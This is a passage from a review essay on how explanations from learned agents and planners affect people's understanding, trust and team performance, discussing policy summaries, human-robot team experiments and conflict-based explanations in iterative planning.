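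Mixing did not help in every case either. One agent's rewards were designed to make it avoid water, and it mostly failed at jumping onto logs, but people thought it needed practice everywhere. They also could not tell how often each situation came up. Amir and Amir had already recommended telling viewers this, so that they don't give one event too much weight.

Written summaries can include that information. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had a language model describe the patterns. According to one summary, the agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps. According to another, an agent avoided single obstacles reliably but wavered when they were close together. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and recognised the agent from them at least as well. But a language model can invent patterns, and people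 who read only its summary can't check it against the behaviour, which a video would show them. Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with those of six experts and found no significant inventions, but the agents operated in small grid worlds that were easy to describe in words.

### Choosing examples for a particular person

How well a summary works also depends on how its viewer generalises from it. Some people may expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar clip, while others work out the agent's goal and reason from that. A clip that corrects one person's misunderstanding may therefore be redundant for another. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, argue that designers need to consider which approach people are using.

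Qian and Unhelkar's AI Teacher chooses examples by estimating what the user already believes. It starts with a list of policies that she might think the agent follows and gives each a probability b(e). After she sees the agent take action a in state s, the program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

b′(e) ∝ πₑ(a | s) · b(e)

Here πₑ(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take action a in state s if it followed policy e. Suppose a user watching a rescue robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it does the nearest job first, a 30% chance that it always goes to the patient first and a 20% chance that it always puts out fires first, which is the correct policy. If she sees it put out a fire right beside it while the patient is far away, she can rule out "patient first", but her belief in "nearest first" rises to 71% (0.5 ÷ 0.7). If she instead sees it pass the patient to reach a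 distant fire, she can rule out both wrong policies.

AI Teacher searches several examples ahead for the sequence that should let the user predict the agent's behaviour in as many states as possible. The user also helps to produce the explanation, because she can set up a situation herself and ask what the agent would do, and the program gives her short quizzes.

In the experiment, 24 people learned about three simulated robots from 25 examples each. They learned about one robot with AI Teacher, one with an earlier method that chose all the examples for them, and one by asking only their own questions. Afterwards, they correctly predicted 75% of the robots' actions on average. The hardest robot to understand had only 400 states, but it sometimes drove backwards, which people did not expect. Many found the recycling robot intuitive, although it had 80,000 states.

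AI Teacher produced higher average prediction scores than the earlier method for every robot, including 90% against 68% for the recycling robot. But the overall effect of teaching method was not statistically significant for predicting actions (p = 0.17) or identifying the robot's goals (p = 0.22). AI Teacher also differed from the earlier method in both taking questions and how it selected examples, so the comparison can't separate their effects. People who relied entirely on their own questions did about as well as those who used AI Teacher, so the experiment gives little evidence that modelling the user's beliefs helped. People liked asking questions, and 92% rated their own examples as important to their learning.

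### Teams of learned agents

If the nurse works with several robots, she may understand each one but not know what they will do together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams in which every agent has its own policy and sees only what is nearby. No agent has a record of the whole job, so their method builds one from the order in which each agent did its tasks.

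The result is a Hasse diagram, a chart with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones. Suppose robot 1 fetches a harness and then moves a bed with robot 2, while robot 3 clears a corridor. The chart has an arrow from the harness to the bed but none between the bed and the corridor, because the agents' records don't show which came first. If someone asks when the robots move the bed, the program answers that they must have the harness and that they *may* need a clear corridor. It can also answer questions about why the robots failed to do a task and what they do next.

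Twenty people answered six questions about who did what and in which order, using either these summaries or separate flowcharts for each agent. They got 4.25 right on average with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. However, they rated the summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. In a second study, 21 people predicted what teams would do, using either the program's answers or answers merged from the separate flowcharts. They did significantly better with the program's answers on all three types of question, and rated those answers higher on every quality, including trustworthiness.

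The flowcharts were a weak comparison because they didn't show how the agents coordinated. Each Hasse diagram is also exact for only one run. With nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so a user who sees one diagram has the same problem as someone who sees a single clip of the robot. Boggess and colleagues dealt with this in their first study by showing the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods.

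### The format people like and the format that helps

People can read a policy directly if it is small enough. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave a simulated self-driving car a policy in the form of a decision tree that chose an action after at most three questions. They could therefore explain the policy completely and faithfully, and vary only the format. Each of 231 people saw it as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements.

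People watched four short clips of the car and predicted its next few actions, first without the explanation and then with it. Each time they also gave their confidence, c, from 0.2 to 1. The main score was

score = Σ c·δ (with the explanation) − Σ c·δ (without it)

where δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.4 to a right one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.2 points. Someone who stays wrong but becomes less sure also gains a little, so the score rewards people for knowing when they don't know.

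Readers of the tree correctly predicted about 1.1 more of the four clips than readers of the plain text, and about 1.3 more than readers of the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. They also found the program harder to use than any other format, yet its readers scored significantly better than readers of the simplified text. A hospital that chose the explanation nurses rated most useful could therefore end up with the one that left them worst at predicting what the robot would do.

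The best format also depended on the reader. The text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience, some of whom found the program baffling. None of the formats had a clear effect on trust ratings, even those that led to better predictions.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied people's first impression of the car. Before making their predictions, everyone watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed, though the same policy drove it in both. Those who saw the crash viewed the agent less favourably afterwards, but they were no worse at using the explanation to predict its actions. The crash may also have lowered their trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, and Tambwekar and Gombolay drew no conclusion about this.

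## Do explanations from an agent improve a team's work?

People see policy summaries before they start working with an agent. During a shared task, the agent can explain each choice as it makes it, so a nurse doesn't have to work out from old clips why a robot is leaving the corridor now. Researchers have mostly tested these explanations in computer games, where they can count correct decisions, completed missions or points. The results depend heavily on what the agent reveals.

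### Confidence and sensor readings

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) paired people with a simulated robot that scouts a town. On each mission the team searches eight buildings. The robot scans a building and declares it safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who enters a dangerous building without the gear dies, and the team has to search the whole town again.

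The robot chooses what to declare by solving a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a model of decisions in which the agent can't see the true state of the world. The model has six parts:

⟨S, A, P, Ω, O, R⟩

S is the set of possible states, such as gunmen being in the café or not. A is the set of actions, and P gives the probability of each outcome of an action. Ω is the set of possible sensor readings, and O gives the probability of each reading in each state. R is the reward, which here rises with the number of buildings searched and the teammate's health, and falls as time passes.

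Since the robot can't observe the state directly, it keeps a belief b(s), the probability it assigns to each state. When a sensor gives a reading ω, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s) ∝ O(ω | s) · b(s)

It then works out the expected reward of declaring the building safe and of declaring it dangerous, and picks the higher.

Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates that a program fills in from this model. The belief supplies the number in "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The readings supply sentences about what each sensor has found. The program can also state the risk of going in without gear, which is

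Σₛ b(s) · Pr(injury | s, no gear)

These messages are faithful in one important respect, because their numbers come from the same model that made the choice.

An invented example shows why the confidence figure is useful. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% estimate that a building contains gunmen. Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time but never gives a false alarm. If the camera shows nothing, the odds of gunmen fall from 1:1 to 0.3:1. Its microphone picks up suspicious talk in 60% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of those without, and friendly talk in the rest. Suspicious talk triples the odds to 0.9:1, which leaves the robot 53% confident that the building is safe. Friendly talk halves them to 0.15:1, which makes it 87% confident. If the robot reported only the more likely possibility, it would say "safe" both times, and its teammate couldn't tell the two cases apart.

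In the experiment, 202 people each played three missions with one version of the robot. The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. These are the results for the low-ability robot:

| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust (1–7) | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed |
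|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 52% | 72% | 74% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 43% | 74% | 77% |
| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 94% | 87% | 82% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 97% | 92% | 85% |

The two-sensor message reported the readings from the chemical sensor and the faulty camera. A teammate who suspected the camera still could not tell whether there were gunmen inside. The three-sensor message added the microphone, so a teammate who read that the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up hostile voices had a good reason to put on the gear. Part of the benefit therefore came from extra evidence about the building, which differs slightly from insight into the robot's reasoning.

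*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, appears to describe a subset of the same data, covering 140 people, so the two papers amount to one experiment. It gives the robot's error rate as 16.7%. From that rate and the reported averages, we can estimate how often people wrongly accepted or rejected the low-ability robot's recommendations. Without an explanation, they accepted about 57% of its wrong recommendations and rejected about 22% of its right ones. With the confidence figure, those rates were about 28% and 4%. The estimates are rough, partly because people who died had to repeat buildings, but they suggest that both over-reliance and under-reliance fell.

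The trust ratings are harder to interpret. People who saw the faulty robot's confidence trusted it (6.15) almost as much as others trusted the perfect robot with the same kind of message (6.18). If trust should depend on how often the robot's verdict is right, those ratings are badly calibrated. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its messages made it more useful. This is reasonable, since a scout that reports when its verdict is uncertain helps a team more than one that doesn't. People who saw the confidence figure also said they understood the robot's decision-making much better, though the figure didn't show how the robot worked and could not have led them to the broken camera.

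With the high-ability robot, explanations had no significant effect on trust or performance. People who received no explanation already followed 93% of its recommendations. They completed 77% of their missions, compared with 92–95% for people who received explanations, so there may have been a real benefit that the study could not detect with groups of this size.

The experiment had two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues recruited the group without explanations in an earlier round than the two groups with helpful messages, and everyone they excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. For the low-ability robot, they planned for 50 people across the two groups with helpful messages but analysed 37. Even if the 13 missing people had failed every mission, their groups' combined success rate would have been about 71%, still well above 52%.

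### Which probability to show

Other experiments on uncertainty have had mixed results. Luo, Du and Yang review some of them in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*. McGuirl and Sarter found that 15 instructor pilots had fewer stalls caused by icing when they received continual updates on their decision aid's confidence. Bagheri and Jamieson found no benefit from telling people roughly how often an aid would catch a problem.

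Du, Huang and Yang tested a possible reason for the difference with 60 people and an imperfect threat detector. People relied on it more appropriately, and the team did better, when they saw how likely its current verdict was to be right, or how often it was right overall, than when they saw how often it caught real threats and correctly dismissed false ones. The rates can be very different. Suppose a detector catches 90% of threats and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. If only 5% of cases are threats, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

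(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

A person deciding whether to act on an alarm needs the 32%, and few people can work it out from the 90%.

A larger comparison was less favourable to confidence scores. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested six kinds of explanation and a condition without any on 286 people. The six were feature importance, confidence scores (given as probabilities), decision trees, counterfactuals (what would have to change for the agent to decide differently), plain language and similar past cases. Counterfactuals did well, while confidence scores had clear shortcomings. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, whose robot was less confident when its sensors disagreed, which was when it tended to be wrong. A confidence score that stays high when the agent is wrong wouldn't warn people of the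 error.

### Listing the options

An agent can also answer the question "why not that?" by showing the alternatives it rejected. Luo, Du and Yang (2020), in *Enhancing autonomy transparency*, tried this with Treasure Hunter, a game in which the player searches a grid of 16 squares for a gold bar worth 500 points. The player loses 10 points for each new square, 100 for falling into a pit, and 1,000 for meeting a monster, which also ends the game. A breeze means that a neighbouring square contains a pit, and a stench means that one contains the monster.

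An assistant uses logic to work out which squares could contain a pit or the monster, and recommends the one with the highest expected score. If it can rule out both dangers, it assigns equal probability to the gold and an empty square, so the expected score is 0.5 × 500 = 250. If it can rule out the monster but not a pit, it assigns a probability of one third each to a pit, the gold and an empty square, so the expected score is (−100 + 500 + 0) / 3 ≈ 133. A display lists every available square with these probabilities and scores, and marks the recommended one with a red star. Players without the display see only the star.

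Luo and colleagues recruited 34 people and analysed data from 28. Each person played five maps with the display and five without. Trust rose to about 8 on a nine-point scale over the five maps with the display, but hardly changed without it and ended at about 6.8. People also accepted more recommendations with the display (p = 0.01).

The 2020 paper and the later one analyse the same experiment but give different impressions of whether the display improves performance. The 2020 paper fits a statistical model in which the display increases trust, trust increases acceptance and acceptance increases the score, and finds every link significant. The later paper compares scores with and without the display and finds no significant difference, though it prints the same test statistics for score as for acceptance, presumably by mistake. This comparison matters more for anyone deciding whether to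 add the display. The experimenters controlled who saw the display on which maps, but not how much people trusted the assistant or how often they accepted its advice, so the links from trust to acceptance and from acceptance to score may partly reflect differences between players.

There was also little room for improvement. The assistant playing alone scored 91% of what a player who could see the whole map would have scored, and people followed its advice nearly all the time. Luo and colleagues conclude that the display made trust better calibrated, since such a good assistant deserved more trust. But by that standard, any message that persuaded people to trust the assistant more would have improved calibration. Showing that the display helps people trust the assistant at the right times would have required an assistant that sometimes gave bad advice.

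### What, why and what next

How much should an agent reveal? The usual framework for this question comes from Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who published it in 2014 as the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen. The framework has three matching levels of information about an agent:

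| Level | What the agent reveals | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what | Its goal and current action | "Taking the service lift to the laboratory" |
| 2: why | Its reasoning | "A patient's bed is blocking the main corridor" |
| 3: what next | Its predictions, and how uncertain they are | "Arriving in six minutes, probably on time" |

Some early evidence favoured agents that reveal more. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues summarise, people managed a group of unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. Trust and team performance both rose when the agent gave its reasons, and rose again when it also stated its uncertainty.

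Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that an extra detail can do harm. In their simulation, people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering questions from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three missions, six of which were wrong. The commander's messages gave people enough information to spot the wrong recommendations.

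The first experiment had 60 people in three groups. One group saw only the recommendation from the agent, RoboLeader. Another also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. In the second experiment, another 60 people could see hazards on both the original route and the alternative. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer and showed how it had weighed each hazard.

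| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
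| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust (12–84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people accepted 54% of the agent's wrong recommendations when it gave no reason and 19% when it gave one, and the reason didn't slow their decisions. When the agent also gave the report's age, they accepted 44%. Wright and colleagues call this over-reliance complacency, and think the age encouraged it because it was ambiguous. Nobody had told people how to weigh a four-hour-old report against a one-hour-old one, so they may have left the judgement to the agent. Alternatively, the precise figure may have made the recommendation look better founded.

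The effect on overall performance was weaker. People who saw a reason made 1.6 more correct decisions than those who didn't, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The drop after adding the age was not significant either. The evidence that ambiguous detail encourages complacency is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers the total score.

The group that made the best decisions trusted the agent least. The difference in trust between the two groups that saw reasons was significant (p = 0.029). Wright and colleagues suggest that a plain reason made people more critical, which they needed to be because the agent was wrong a third of the time. Someone who measured only trust would have chosen the message that included the report's age.

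In the second experiment, neither reasons nor the report's age had a significant effect. Even the group without reasons accepted only one wrong recommendation on average, but it rejected nearly four right ones, compared with fewer than one in the first experiment. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable than those within one, but the extra map information seems to have made people more willing to overrule the agent, whether it was right or wrong.

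### Levels and displays

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey) tested the three levels more directly, with two displays for each. Its 180 participants defended cities from missiles, some of which would have missed anyway. Each participant saw one of the six displays and played some sessions with an agent that did the aiming for them and was right 80% of the time.

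Daronnat and colleagues conclude that explaining *what* the agent is doing improves performance, while explaining *why* raises trust. Their figures only loosely support this. The table shows how much each display changed people's performance compared with playing unaided, and how much people trusted the display. The performance measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threatening missiles that people hit with the share of their hits that were on real threats.

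| Display | Level | Change in F1 | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | What | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| Numbers showing which missiles to hit first | What | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| Squares sized by the agent's priorities | Why | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| Predicted paths of the missiles | Why | +0.04 | 4.75 |
| Lines showing the agent's planned order | What next | −0.08 | 4.05 |
| Graph of the team's performance | What next | +0.01 | 4.30 |

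One "what" display helped and the other hurt, while both "why" displays helped. The design of each display seems to have mattered at least as much as its level. Some of the labels are also debatable, since people can learn little about what the agent will do next from a graph of the team's past performance.

A bigger problem is that these figures come from sessions without the aiming agent. People did all the aiming themselves, so the display aided their own judgement rather than explaining a teammate's actions. People scored higher when the agent was aiming, with or without a display. The experiment is useful evidence about how to mark targets on a screen, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent should explain itself to a partner.

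### Sharing intentions and policies

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, used a version of the game Overcooked in which a person and an agent share a kitchen and have 50 seconds to prepare as many dishes as they can. Sixty people played 50 rounds each. For half of them, the screen also showed the agent's intentions at three levels: its overall goal, its next step and its immediate movement.

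People who saw these intentions trusted the agent more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019). They also pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046), but their scores were no better (p = 0.37) and on average looked slightly worse. This result resembles that of the block-fetching experiment by Harbers and colleagues, where people felt better informed when the agent stated its purpose but finished no faster.

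The agent in the kitchen was a fairly weak partner. Teams tended to score lower when the agent did a larger share of the work and higher when the person was more active. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that in this game people did better by acting on their own than by trying to coordinate. When the agent shared its intentions, its perceived contribution also rose more than its actual one. The extra trust may therefore have been unwarranted, although a questionnaire at the end can't show whether people relied on the agent at the wrong moments.

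An agent can also reveal the policy behind its intentions. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) used the building game Minecraft to study teams whose members had not worked together before. A simplified view of the agent's policy helped novices, though it could also overload them. Experts did worse with it. Paleja and colleagues think experts gained too little from the information to make up for the attention it took. Averaging over both groups could easily have hidden these opposite effects.

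### When the agent refuses to help

Explanations may matter more when an agent does something its teammate dislikes. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was helping someone evacuate, out of the player's sight. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases it came back after 30 seconds.

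Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

| | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason hardly reduced the initial fall in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without the reason was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size, so the questionnaire provides little evidence that the reason helped.

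They also report no measure of how well the teams fought fires. The robot's reason was true, but players had no way to check it, so a plausible false reason might have regained just as much trust. A nurse whose delivery robot ignores her call would have the same difficulty. If the robot was carrying urgent blood for another ward, she is right to forgive it, but she can't tell from its message alone whether it was.

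### Better decisions or only more trust

| Experiment and explanation | Trust | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, unreliable robot: confidence or three sensors | Higher | Much better |
| Wang and colleagues, unreliable robot: two sensors | No clear change | No clear change |
| Wang and colleagues, reliable robot | No clear change | No clear change |
| Luo and colleagues: list of options | Higher | No clear change |
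| Wright and colleagues, first experiment: reason | Slightly lower, not significant | Fewer wrong recommendations accepted |
| Wright and colleagues, second experiment: reason | No clear change | No clear change |
| Le Guillou and colleagues: intentions | Higher | No clear change |
| Webb and colleagues: reason for refusing | Better recovery on one of two measures | Not reported |

People's decisions improved most clearly with Wang and colleagues' unreliable robot and in Wright and colleagues' first experiment. In both, the agent made a fair number of mistakes, the explanation helped people recognise them, and people had a better option, such as wearing the gear or keeping to the original route. Trust rose in one case and, if anything, fell in the other, so changes in trust did not indicate whether the team's work had improved.

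At least one of these conditions was missing in the studies where explanations raised trust but not performance. The Treasure Hunter assistant made few mistakes for people to catch. People could tell from the kitchen agent's intentions where it was going, but not when they would do better to ignore it.

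## How do explanations help a person and a planner settle on a plan?

In most of the team experiments, the goal was fixed and people could only follow or overrule the agent. With a planner, a person can also change what she asks for. Suppose a nurse has four errands for the delivery robot, but its battery won't last for all of them. The planner proposes a route that covers two. She asks why it leaves out the linen, and the planner's explanation is that the robot can't both bring the linen and deliver the blood sample on one charge. She decides which matters more, and the planner generates a new plan. They repeat this process until she has a plan she can accept.

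This is called iterative planning. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) takes the workflow from a 2012 proposal by David Smith and uses the example of a space mission whose plan has to satisfy researchers from several fields. People often can't score their wishes until they know what each one would make them give up, so it is hard to have the planner maximise a total score instead. The nurse may call the linen essential, then change her mind when she learns that it rules out the blood sample. She may also discover a wish only when she sees a plan that breaks it, such as that samples shouldn't travel with dirty laundry.

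### Conflicts and corrections

The planner's answers use two kinds of goal sets. A minimal unsolvable set, or conflict, is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, even though dropping any one of them would make the others in the group achievable. A minimal correction set, or correction, is a group of goals that the person can drop to make the rest achievable, but only if she drops all of them. "Minimal" means that the set contains no unnecessary goals, so one correction may still be larger than another.

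Suppose the robot's battery holds 8 units, and each errand uses a fixed amount whatever else the robot does:

| Errand | Battery units |
|---|---|
| A: take the blood sample to the laboratory | 5 |
| B: bring linen to the ward | 4 |
| C: fetch medicines from the pharmacy | 3 |
| D: deliver meal trays | 4 |

A and B together need 9 units, as do A and D, so {A, B} and {A, D} are conflicts. The other four pairs fit, but B, C and D together need 11 units, so {B, C, D} is the third conflict. The robot can't do A, B and C together either, but that isn't a separate conflict because A and B already conflict.

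A correction has to remove at least one errand from every conflict. There are four ways to do this without dropping anything unnecessarily:

| Drop | Keep | Battery units used |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 7 |
| A, C | B, D | 8 |
| A, D | B, C | 7 |
| B, D | A, C | 8 |

Suppose the planner proposes A and C, and the nurse asks, "Why not B?" The only conflict between B and the errands in the plan is {A, B}, so the answer is that she would have to give up A, the blood sample. She asks a porter to take the sample, and the planner offers B and D. If she asks "Why not C?", the answer is that the robot can't add C while doing both B and D. If she asks "How could I get C?", the answer is to drop either B or D. The planner uses the conflicts to answer "Why not C?" and the corrections to answer "How could I get C?"

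Krarup and colleagues answered "why not" questions by making an alternative plan that includes what the person asked for and comparing it with the original. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) object in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* that the two plans may differ in ways unrelated to the question. For example, the alternative might use another lift only because the planner found that route first. A conflict, by contrast, holds for every possible plan. If {A, B} is a conflict, no plan can achieve both A and B, so the nurse has to choose between them.

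The goals can also concern how the robot does its work. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues extended the method to goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A conflict can then include goals such as "deliver the sample before the linen" and "never use the main corridor", as well as errands.

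### Why the sets are expensive to compute

In the battery example, the program can find the conflicts by addition alone. But real errands share corridors and have deadlines, so how much battery the robot uses to fetch the linen depends on where else it is going. The program therefore has to call a planner to check whether a given set of goals is achievable.

One method starts by testing whether a plan can achieve all the goals. If none can, it tests each selection that leaves out one goal, then repeats this for every selection that fails. A failed selection is a conflict if it becomes achievable no matter which goal is removed. Another method starts with no goals and adds them one by one. For the four errands, a simple version of the first method tests 14 of the 16 possible selections. With 20 goals there are more than a million selections, and each test is a planning problem that may itself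 be hard.

The list of conflicts can also be very long. If the robot could do any 10 of 20 errands but never 11, every group of 11 would be a conflict, and there are 167,960 such groups. No nurse could read them all, even if the computer found them quickly.

Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues saved work by exploring the states the agent can reach in a single search, instead of starting again for each selection of goals. They tested this on 1,517 benchmark tasks. When the budget was a quarter of the cost of the best known plan, one new method found all the conflicts in 1,189 tasks, compared with 1,026 for the better of the earlier methods. When the budget was three quarters of that cost, the new method did so in 745 tasks and the earlier one in 522. The new method therefore failed to find all the conflicts in about half the tasks with the larger budget, which allows more combinations of goals.

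Answering one question takes less computation than preparing for all of them. If the nurse asks about the linen, the program can treat the linen as compulsory and look only for conflicts among the other goals. The experiments with users mostly kept answers quick by fixing the goals and computing every conflict beforehand, but this prevented participants from adding a goal halfway through. Being able to do so is one of the main reasons for planning iteratively.

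### Do people find better plans?

Eifler and Hoffmann's first study had only six participants, all planning researchers from their own group. In the task, two trucks had three units of fuel each, and there were 11 wishes about deliveries, roads and the order of events. Each wish was worth 1 to 3 points, and the best possible total was 14. Participants chose which wishes to enforce, saw a plan and tried again, up to ten times. Three of them could also ask why a plan left out a wish.

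Those three all reached 9 points, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the other three, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. Including the person who gave up, that group averaged 7.3. The researchers who could ask questions rated the explanations 3.66 out of 5 for helpfulness. The samples are too small to support a conclusion about performance, but the study revealed a gap in the tool. Almost everyone began by choosing wishes that could not all be met, and the tool did not yet let them ask why.

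*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger study, which analysed 100 people on each of three tasks, half with explanations and half without. Those with explanations could now also ask why no plan existed. The tasks were to plan a parent's afternoon of errands and children's activities, package deliveries with limited fuel, and a Mars rover's schedule. Many people did more than one task.

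On the parent's afternoon task, people with explanations had significantly better plans throughout the 30 minutes. On the delivery task, their plans were significantly better from 15 minutes onwards. On the rover task there was no significant difference, and the two groups were almost level at the end (p = 0.88). The rover task had 102 conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 for the other two, so people may have needed more practice to use the explanations. People who had used the tool before did better on this task than newcomers.

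This is the best evidence that explanations naming conflicts improve the final plan, though the comparison may overstate their benefit. The researchers excluded anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question. If people who ask questions are also more persistent, excluding the others would raise the group's average even if the answers didn't help.

The points also fit poorly with the method's purpose. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that iterative planning is meant for preferences that people can't express as scores, but without scores they could not have told which plan was better. They withheld the scores from the planner, which could otherwise have used existing algorithms to find the best plan without human help. The experiments therefore show that explanations help people understand trade-offs, but not how much they help someone who is still working out what she wants.

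### Asking in ordinary language

In these tools, people chose a question from a menu and received a list of conflicts. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, put a language model between the person and the planner. A parent can type "Do I have time to buy shoes?", and the model turns this into a formal query about whether the plan can include shopping. A conventional program computes the answer from the conflicts and corrections, and the model puts it into words. The system handles six types of question, including "What if I insist on this?" and "How can I make the task solvable?"

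The model also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any. In the main experiment, 61.7% of the questions people asked the model were ones it had suggested.

The experiment used another parent's afternoon, with 19 activities, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The best plan dropped six activities and scored 27 points. One of the six was a drink with friends, which was among the five most valuable activities, so simply choosing the highest-scoring ones would not work. People had 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for a better plan. They used either the language model or a menu with template answers:

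| | Language model | Menu and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Minutes spent | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The small difference in scores was not statistically significant. People using the language model asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several queries, and their questions produced 41.7 queries on average. They rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Most conversations were short, and half ended after one question and one answer.

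In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but the menu group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversational answers build on one another. Another possible explanation is that people who tried harder both asked more questions and planned better. I put more weight on the comparison between the groups, which shows that people preferred the conversation but not that it led to better plans.

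The experiment could not show whether either interface was better than no explanations, because it had no group without them. Fouilhé and colleagues left that group out because the 2022 study had already made the comparison. All the results come from one task and from lay users, who could see which activities each sample plan included but not the plan itself. Expert planners might ask harder questions and gain more from phrasing them freely.

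### Giving only the reasons that matter

With 224 conflicts, an honest answer can easily be too long. The person's question can help narrow it, because asking "Why this rather than that?" shows which reasons she needs. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, applied this idea to belief-desire-intention agents, which choose among ready-made ways of reaching a goal according to what they believe and prefer.

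One of his examples is an agent that wants coffee. It takes its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes a cup. The full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop

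If someone asks why the agent took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the answer keeps only two parts of the full explanation, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Either card would have let the agent get coffee from the kitchen, so its reasons for going there don't explain which card it chose. Winikoff's algorithm finds the point in the agent's tree of goals where the two options separate and removes reasons that belong only to earlier choices. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, once the full answer had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length however long the full answer became.

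Winikoff then tested the short answers on people. He collected 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared full and contrastive versions for each scenario.

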